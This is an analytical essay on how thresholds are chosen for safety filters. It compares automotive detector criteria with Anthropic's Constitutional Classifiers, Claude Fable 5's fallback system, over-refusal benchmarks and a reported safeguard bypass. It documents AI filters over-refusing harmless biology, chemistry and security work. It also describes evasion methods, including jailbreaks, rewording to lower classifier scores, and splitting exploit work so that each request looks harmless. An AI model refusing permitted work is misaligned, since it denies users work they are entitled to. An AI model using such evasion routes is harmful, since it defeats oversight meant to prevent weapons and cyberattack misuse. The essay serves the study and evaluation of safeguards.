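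The threshold may also fail when conditions change. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) test this for a lidar detector. They trained four networks and merged their results into one detector, which rejects a detection when the networks disagree too much about it. They chose the cut-off so that, on average, no more than a set share of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong. They then used the same cut-off at long range instead of short, in rain instead of clear weather, or on a different data set with a detector trained on it.

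A cut-off set in clear weather to limit wrong detections to 10% let through about 17% in rain. The detector still separated real cars from false ones about as well as before. The area under its ROC curve, a common measure of this, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer who looked only at the curve would have seen no problem. But a larger share of all its detections was wrong in rain, 42% instead of 33%, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames. This is the effect of prevalence again. The rain scenes also came from different places and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

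At a stricter limit of 1%, some cut-offs did hold under the new condition, but they kept at most 29% of the correct car detections. Patel and Jung therefore want a target for missed objects as well as the one for false detections. They don't derive either limit from a rate of harm, which they leave to the vehicle manufacturer.

Even these results overstate the evidence, because they treat each frame as independent. When whole recordings are counted instead, 235 of the 240 comparisons are inconclusive. To set a cut-off at the 1% limit, a developer needs at least 299 independent recordings of each condition, and another 368 to test it. The widely used nuScenes validation set has 150, of which 24 are daytime recordings in rain. The data sets most researchers use to compare detectors are therefore far too small to support such a target.

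Other recent work breaks the acceptance criterion down by scenario. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends a separate validation target for each class of scenario, with its own coverage and confidence. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that a single limit on sensor noise was too strict for four of six driving scenarios, and proposes a noise limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe outcomes. Separate limits let the car do more where it is reliable, but each limit needs its own evidence, so total testing may well increase.

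### What Waymo discloses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the criteria it uses to approve a new software release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve, which use the standard's notion of an acceptance criterion. Several concern collisions. Waymo compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, by severity, with a benchmark for human drivers. It also compares the software with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulated conflicts that other road users start. A separate criterion covers interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

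Waymo also covers needless braking, under the heading "Impeded Progress". It predicts how often and for how long its cars will stop improperly, get stranded or slow down, and compares the result with target rates. It separately assesses stops near high-speed roads, delays to other vehicles and how much these events add to the predicted collision rate. Waymo therefore sets a target for each kind of error, much as the standard suggests, and the targets depend on where and at what scale it wants to operate.

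The paper gives none of the targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and refer to other Waymo publications for how the company sets some of its targets. They also think that all the risks cannot yet be combined into one number, so the final decision is a judgement across the twelve criteria. Waymo (2025) says in its summary that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. Outsiders can see what Waymo counts and what it compares the counts with, but cannot check how many improper stops per million miles it accepts, or whether that number has changed between releases.

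## Constitutional Classifiers: a threshold set by a refusal budget

Waymo does not publish its target for needless stops, but Anthropic publishes comparable figures for the filters that keep its Claude chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper from January 2026, first sets each filter's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of a public set of chats, then compares how well the filters resist attack.

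The filters back up Claude's own training, which jailbreaks often defeat. In a test Anthropic published in February 2025, Claude alone blocked 14% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and Claude with filters blocked more than 95%. Many of the prompts used the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% is a poor measure of how Claude handles a plain request.

### From a list of rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original system, which has two filters, both small language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

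Training starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filters should block and allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows topics such as school chemistry and household cleaners. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every item on the list, both forbidden and allowed. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless requests collected by contractors. If a new danger comes up, they can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

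Including examples from the allowed half of the list in the training data improved robustness by more than 40% at the same limits on refusals. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions tends to score them too high, so its threshold has to go up to stay within the limits, and more harmful requests then fall below it.

A chatbot shows its answer as it writes, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. The output classifier therefore estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as this score passes the threshold. Later tokens can't reverse the decision, so longer answers have more chances to trigger a false positive. If each token of a harmless answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being cut off, which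 uses up the entire refusal budget.

The 2026 system reduces this problem by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens (16 in training), so that one stray score can't stop an answer. Making a car confirm a detection over several frames works the same way, and both methods delay the response to a real hazard. Even without averaging, the original system stopped the answer only after something harmful had come out in 117 of 10,000 test attacks.

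### The budget

In 2025 the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept those that met three limits on refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single questions. On *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points. Of the remaining combinations, the researchers chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks. This is almost exactly a Neyman-Pearson choice, with the limit on false positives.

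The 2026 paper replaces the three limits with one, a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. When classifiers refuse the same share of ordinary chats, the one that stops more attacks is better at that operating point. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, a probe that used the activations of every layer of Claude let through about 1.4%, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Averaging their scores did better than either alone.

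Neither paper derives its limits from a rate of harm, whereas a carmaker following ISO 21448 would. The 2025 paper justifies its limits on the grounds that frequent refusals frustrate legitimate users. That is a sensible concern for a company, but it doesn't determine how many successful attacks are tolerable, and by itself it would lead to the same limit for a filter against insults as for one against nerve agents.

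Anthropic did adjust the limits when the outcome was unacceptable, but toward fewer refusals. Its first prototype put robustness first and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. More than 3,000 hours of paid attacks produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. Better training then cut refusals under the same CBRN rules to about 1.74%. The improved version also stopped more of the attacks recorded against the prototype, so it had a better curve as well as a different threshold. But this comparison favors the improved version, because nobody had yet had the chance to design attacks against it.

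### A cascade can afford false positives

The 2026 paper replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question, and adds a filter that uses little compute in front of the classifier that uses more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares the added filter to a junior employee in a shop who, when unsure about something, "escalates it to a manager".

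In the version that Anthropic calls production-grade, a probe on Claude's own activations scores every exchange. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 out of a million requests. About 500 of those end in a refusal, so roughly 99% of the escalated requests go through without the user needing to know about the second check.

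The cost formula explains why the probe's threshold can be so low. A false positive in the first stage uses only a little computing time, while a miss is usually final, because an exchange that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the larger classifier. An earlier cascade in the same paper used a first-stage threshold that caught the vast majority of known attacks, and applied the 0.1% refusal budget only to the second stage.

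The other reason for the design is to save compute. In that earlier cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 43% as much compute as running the second model on all traffic. A probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all the remaining compute goes to the 5.5% of traffic it passes on.

### Four systems compared

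The paper compares four systems that Anthropic both deployed and opened to paid attackers:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
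| Production-grade (probe and classifier) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The costs are relative to the last-generation system.

Elsewhere the paper gives the 2025 system a refusal rate of 0.38%, not 0.073%, and doesn't explain the difference. The two figures most likely come from different systems with different refusal budgets. For the comparison, the researchers built their own version of the old design and calibrated it to 0.1% on WildChat, while the 2025 limits were between 0.5% and 5%. They also extended the rules from chemical weapons to all CBRN weapons, but that should have raised the refusal rate.

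The figures were also measured differently. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The 0.073% comes from the first week of deployment on production traffic. If the newer figures count single queries, as the paper's definition of the flag rate suggests, they will be lower than a per-conversation rate for the same filter, because one conversation can contain many queries.

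Anthropic's summary advertises the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but compared with the rebuilt version of the old design, the drop is about a third. The production-grade system also refuses more than either of the two intermediate ones. Its clear improvement is in compute, since it uses an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade.

### What a flag rate leaves out

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The paper defines it as the share of queries refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's summary describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate.

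The slip is fairly minor here. Almost all queries are harmless, and the wrongly flagged ones can't outnumber all the flagged ones, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. But the flag rate doesn't show the filter's precision. The 500 refusals in a million requests could be nearly all mistakes, or mostly real attempts to get weapons information. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged requests, and neither paper reports a count of mistaken refusals from such a sample.

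An average over all traffic also doesn't show which kinds of request are refused most. The 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam for language models, and 26% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. If one request in 1,000 were like the GPQA questions, flagging 26% of them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate. A filter may therefore have a low overall flag rate and still be close to useless to a research chemist.

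Exam questions are not typical of what chemists ask a chatbot, so "Constitutional Classifiers" also reports a test on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer false refusals at the same robustness, and the paper concludes that the problem is mostly one of classifier capability. The later search for filters that need less compute may make these errors more common. The 2026 paper notes, without giving a figure, that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers it was compared with, yet the probe has more than half the weight in the final score.

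### Misses that only attackers can find

Nobody knows how many harmful requests got through in ordinary traffic, because a request that the filters miss looks like any other. Anthropic's evidence on misses comes from red-teaming. Red-teaming of the production-grade system took about 1,736 hours, estimated from usage logs, and included about 198,000 attempts, with rewards of up to $35,000 in some campaigns.

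One vulnerability is a small number to base a ranking on. If the production-grade system were as easy to break as the last-generation one, 198,000 independent attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, they would turn up one or none about half the time. So it is plausible but unproven that the production-grade system is the most robust of the four. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the old one, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000.

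Even this treats attempts as comparable when they were not. Between campaigns, Anthropic changed the rewards, four of the eight questions and the guidance to participants. The systems also protected different Claude models, whose own refusals contribute to the result. The researchers argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it, and their 2025 results support this.

The bigger difficulty is that a vulnerability rate can't be treated as a miss rate, because attackers adapt to the filter, whereas pedestrians don't adapt to a car's detector. A method that works once will generally work again until Anthropic notices it and retrains the filter. The chance that an attack succeeds therefore depends on who is attacking and how long they persist. During the paid programme for the two-stage cascade, no single method got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers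 outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

A public demonstration of the original approach in February 2025 went similarly. According to Anthropic's announcement, the system held for the first five days of the week, but in the last two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it would presumably have patched a live system. Still, in less than a week, participants found jailbreaks that thousands of hours of earlier testing had missed.

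### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks measure false positives directly, using harmless prompts chosen because a model might wrongly refuse them. XSTest, the earliest, has 250 such prompts written by hand, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts written by an automated pipeline. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

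*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) summarises OR-Bench's main finding that, among 32 models from eight families, the safer ones also over-refused more. This is what one would expect if developers had similar classifiers and mostly chose different thresholds. A better classifier reduces both harmful outputs and over-refusals, so the finding doesn't show that the link is unavoidable.

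Recent results suggest that the trade-off has eased for ordinary prompts that merely sound dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six current models on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Some of this could be because developers train on the benchmarks.

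Work on small open models gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that changing how the refusals in the training data are composed, to reduce false refusals, had a negligible effect on general ability. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a model with added safety training refused 1.86% of 913 hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 1.33% for its base model. That is a difference of five prompts, and the researchers' detector recognised refusals only by their opening words.

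A benchmark's refusal rate can also leave out requests blocked by a filter. Jordan logged blocks by the companies' own classifiers separately from the models' refusals, so users may not get an answer even when that refusal rate is low.

### Biology prompts and the shape of the trade-off

RefusalBench tests models on protein design, one of the fields where CBRN filters should have the most trouble. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 tasks in three versions each. The harmless version concerns a human protein with no safety flag, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a protein from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. They sent every prompt to 19 models five times. They also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any model should refuse.

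| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Refused, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Most of these refusals have little effect on an overall flag rate, because few people design proteins. Across the four Claude models tested, the refusal rate for harmless prompts varied by task, from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme and 100% for making a protein more stable, although only three of the 47 tasks involved stability. The study tested each system as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of these refusals were due to Constitutional Classifiers. But nearly all of the Claude refusals came with the same safety-policy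 reason, and every Claude refusal of an openly harmful prompt came from a filter outside the model.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 0.79, and Claude's score falls from 0.67 for Opus 4.5 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7. They call the change to Opus 4.7 a regression because it more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts when the refusal rate on dual-use prompts was already 100%.

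The score is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. It gives a point of over-refusal the same weight as a point of missed dual-use requests, though a developer worried about pandemics would give the misses more weight. It also counts every refused dual-use prompt as a success, although those prompts came with a legitimate research purpose and some of the refusals may be over-refusals. More importantly, none of the prompts is disguised. A filter set to catch disguised requests will flag more innocent ones, and this benchmark measures only those extra false alarms, whether the developer overshot or accepted them deliberately, as Anthropic did with its later model Claude Fable 5.

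The comparison with Grok shows that a system can recognise openly harmful biology requests without refusing a third of ordinary protein design requests. RefusalBench wasn't designed to test whether Grok would hold up as well as Claude against 198,000 attempts by paid attackers.

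## Claude Fable 5: over-blocking by design

Anthropic fixed a limit on refusals for Constitutional Classifiers and looked for the filter that stopped the most attacks within it, but for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it put blocking first. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the filters as "tuned first for robustness" and warns that harmless technical work sometimes sets them off.

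Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. A small group of vetted partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable's filters covered offensive computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter fired in one of Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

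Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That ability is useful for gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. So Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

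Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it used such broad filters because waiting for better ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, over-blocking did little harm to biologists, who would have been using Opus 4.8 in the meantime anyway. This argument weakens with time, because it justifies a crude filter only while a better one is really on the way.

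### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks security requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Requests in the middle are ambiguous, such as a request to find weaknesses in software, which a defender or an attacker might send. The filters are meant to block both ambiguous and harmful requests. Anthropic also sets them to block a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

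The case for a safety margin, which amounts to a lower threshold, is that attackers reword requests until they score low enough to pass. If rewording can lower a score by only a limited amount, lowering the threshold by that amount still catches the requests it would have caught before. In the bell-curve example, with harmless cases centred on 0 and harmful ones on 2, a threshold of 1.64 catches 64% of harmful cases. If attackers learn to lower their scores by one point, it catches only 26%. Lowering the threshold to 0.64 restores recall to 64% but raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 26%.

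Anthropic claims another benefit is that a jailbreak that barely gets past the filter reaches only requests in the margin. This is true of attacks that lower the score a little, but not of an attack that makes a harmful request look entirely ordinary, as the rewritten stories did to Google's probe. Before launch, more than 1,000 hours of paid outside attacks produced no universal jailbreak, although Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test.

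### The claim of under 5% of sessions

On launch day, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in its "early data" more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Given the timing, these sessions presumably came from testers and early customers.

The figure is the share of sessions flagged, while the 0.05% for the production-grade Constitutional Classifiers is a share of requests. If flags were independent and a session had 20 requests, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. With 100 requests per session, it would be about 0.05%. Anthropic gave no session length, so nobody outside the company can compare the two figures.

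Blocking can be low on average but heavy in a few fields, as it was for chemists' questions under the 2025 filters, and outside tests suggest that this happened with Fable 5. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Security researchers reported much the same. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, told SC Media that Fable rejected innocuous tasks "like reading a blog post" if they were even tangentially about security. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a rejection. These are anecdotes from people who were probing the filter, but they are consistent with a filter that has a very wide safety margin.

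### What the benchmark scores measure

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA exam questions. Fable ranked second with 93.18% when the testers sent refused questions to Opus 4.8, and 94th with 55.56% when they counted refusals as wrong answers. The safeguards were on both times, so the gap of about 38 points measures how much Opus 4.8 recovered by answering the refused questions, not the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model.

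The gap also implies that Fable refused at least 38% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 could only add points on questions that Fable refused. That compares with 26% of GPQA questions for the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers. But on the overall Vals Index, counting Fable's refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Other testers saw rates in between. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long tasks with checkable results, Fable refused about 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. These were different tasks, so the drop may not be due to the switch. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, but with 35% of tasks diverted it should be about 21%. The Batch doesn't explain the difference.

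Fable 5.1, the successor that Anthropic released on 1 September, allows a better comparison because the company also published scores for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards, with fallback on, therefore lowered the score by about a twelfth. The next version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on a scientific benchmark, against 75.3% with looser safeguards, a difference that is probably noise.

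### Why fallback lowers the best threshold

In the opening example, a miss cost 99 times as much as a false positive and the best threshold was 1%. Let $f$ be the cost of a needless fallback as a share of the cost of a needless refusal. The threshold becomes

$$t^* = \frac{f\,C_{fp}}{f\,C_{fp}+C_{miss}}.$$

If a fallback is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the filter should fire even when there is a 99.9% chance that the request is harmless. A designer who swaps refusals for fallbacks and leaves the threshold alone is blocking too little. It makes sense to accept more false positives when each one does less harm, so the increase isn't an engineering failure.

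Whether a loss of a tenth is realistic depends on the task. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable scored about 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8, so a user whose question went to Opus lost very little. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of tasks and Fable passed 22.8%. Switching to Opus there lost about 30% of Fable's performance, which puts the threshold nearer 0.3%. Customers buy the stronger model mainly for hard tasks, so the low estimate of the loss probably makes the design look better than it is.

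Several details of the product also raise $f$. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a plain refusal unless they set up the fallback on every request, as Bricken and colleagues warn. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so a false positive early in a long session does more harm than one at the end. For the related model Claude Opus 5.5, the filters also scan files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, so a user can lose the stronger model because of text that somebody else wrote.

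The formula also assumes that a fallback prevents the whole harm, although the weaker model may still give some help. Let $h$ be the share of the harm that remains. Falling back then prevents only $(1-h)\,C_{miss}$, and there is a second threshold, above which the service should refuse altogether:

$$t_{refuse} = \frac{(1-f)\,C_{fp}}{(1-f)\,C_{fp}+h\,C_{miss}}.$$

With $f$ at 0.1 and $h$ at 0.01, the service should answer when the probability of harm is below 0.1%, fall back to the weaker model between 0.1% and about 48%, and refuse above that. If the weaker model does a tenth of the harm, refusal should start at about 8%. In Anthropic's system, Opus 4.8's safeguards serve as this upper threshold, since they can refuse a request that Fable has passed down. Opus 5 and 5.5 have no fallback for attempts to extract a model's private reasoning and refuse them outright.

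### Graded responses in cars and at OpenAI

Emergency braking in cars also commonly has several stages, such as a warning, partial braking and full braking. A needless warning does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so it should have a much lower threshold. Uber's test car in Tempe could sound an alert and slow gently, but did so only after an emergency had lasted a second. This mild response should have come earlier, because a car can act mildly on weak evidence without doing much harm if it is wrong.

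A car also collects more evidence during the mild response, and a few tenths of a second later it can brake harder or release the brakes. Fallback allows much less correction. Opus 4.8's safeguards may stop the request, but if the user's next messages make it plain that she was asking about her own blood test, she has to switch back to Fable herself.

OpenAI used rerouting some months before Anthropic. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted requests that its monitors flagged as risky to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and asked users to report mistakes. Its early checks applied mostly to whole accounts, so a flagged user had to join a verification programme to regain the stronger model. A false positive therefore burdened the user more than one of Anthropic's,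 which applies to a single conversation. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give "safe completions", which answer a doubtful question as far as the safety rules allow, for example with general principles but no working instructions. The user stays on the stronger model, so $f$ can be lower than with a fallback. But the same model has to decide how much detail is too much, and a jailbreak can mislead it, whereas a separate filter gives the attacker a second system to fool. The two methods can be combined.

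### The reported bypass and the export controls

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating a vulnerability. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor and allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the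 same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The tests don't show what the same technique would have got from Fable on harder targets, where the weaker models would have failed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability that the weaker models lacked, but it made that judgement while one of its products was off the market, and nobody else has published a test of the claim.

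The government's public reasons were general and did not address how serious the bypass was. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This assessment covers the filters as a whole, and Anthropic is its only public source.

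Outside coverage was less likely to call the bypass minor. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also in The Batch, reports that the Amazon researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack, then gives Anthropic's objection. The newsletter discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. It questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, and argues that if they do, companies need to know in advance what standard they must meet. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks.

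The government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not give the number of trials, and the figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure recall against other techniques. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

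On Anthropic's account, this was a poor trade for public safety. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which the company had just shown could produce the same demonstration, so $h$ for this behaviour was close to 1 and blocking it prevented almost no harm. The change makes sense if $C_{miss}$ includes the damage a miss does to the company. One reported bypass had taken its best model off the market for 19 days. A developer facing that risk will set a lower threshold than public harm alone would justify, and more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests will be blocked.

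Some users complained in early July that Fable had become worse at basic biology questions and coding. The coding complaints are consistent with the new classifier. Anthropic announced no change to the biology filter at that point, so users who complained about biology may have run into the filter it shipped in June.

### The biology update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the launch filter for biology with a narrower one. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's list of rules, with expert advice on which harmless uses to exempt, and then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, fallbacks in biology fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. The new filter would still block most of the protein-design tasks in RefusalBench.

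The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that the old filter had become a running joke and had stopped some users' sessions mid-task. It quotes an observer saying that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic published no miss rate with the update. It says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, meaning research with both good and dangerous applications. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.64 flags 26% of harmless cases and catches 91% of undisguised harmful ones. Raising the threshold to about 1.76 would cut false positives by 85%, but the filter would then catch only 59% of the harmful cases. A better classifier could make the same cut and still catch 91% if it moved the centre of the harmful cases from 2 to about 3.1. Retraining with better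 rules probably did improve the classifier, but a higher threshold would also reduce fallbacks, so the reduction alone doesn't show which change caused it. NHTSA left the same question open when it accepted Zoox's software update.

### The security update

Anthropic loosened its security filters with Fable 5.1, and users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 was not. Blocks on such requests were correct under the old rules, so permitting the requests reduced interventions without making the classifier any better at telling requests apart. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something its rules don't intend to block, so it can lower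 its count by rewriting the rules. Under that definition, a legitimate virologist sent to Opus 5 isn't counted.

Anthropic did, though, publish evidence on both errors for its security filters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new filters "fully saturate" the company's own set of harmful examples, meaning they catch essentially all of them. They block much less defensive coding than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Opus 5's. An automated attacker with 400 attempts per task did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The card has no corresponding section on how much harmful biology the biology filters catch.

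A saturated test can't show whether the filter has got slightly worse, so the attacks are more informative. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions the testers got one by combining Fable's permitted answers with the work of a weaker model. Each request looked harmless on its own, so no threshold on single requests would have stopped the testers without also blocking much ordinary programming. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. The testers' result is consistent with that, since the weaker model supplied the critical steps.

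### The filters move with the models

Anthropic ties its filters to how capable a model is, so the same question can get an answer from one model and a fallback from its successor. Opus 5 answers biology questions with no special fallback, while Opus 5.5, released in September, has biology filters similar to Fable 5's and hands flagged requests to Opus 5. This is consistent with the cost formula, because a miss can do more harm when the model is stronger. The over-blocking, which Anthropic presented in June as a temporary trade-off for early access, has therefore spread to a second line of models. By November the company was selling Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still warns that many biology and security queries will go to Opus models.

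The cost of a false positive has also changed. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the filters blocked before any output. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it now charges for such requests when certain filters, including the biology filter, block them, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. An attacker who sends thousands of variations pays for each blocked request, but so does a biology student whose innocent question is blocked. Anthropic says it chose the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but it doesn't give the rates.

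### Verified access as a second threshold

A filter that uses only the text of a request has to treat a professional virologist and an anonymous stranger alike. Verifying users lets the company use a different prior, the probability of harm before anyone reads the request. Suppose one in 200 people who send a certain virology question intends harm. That probability, 0.5%, is above a threshold of 0.1%, so the request goes to the weaker model. If bad intent is 100 times rarer among verified researchers, the probability is about 0.005% when one of them sends the same question, and Fable should answer it.

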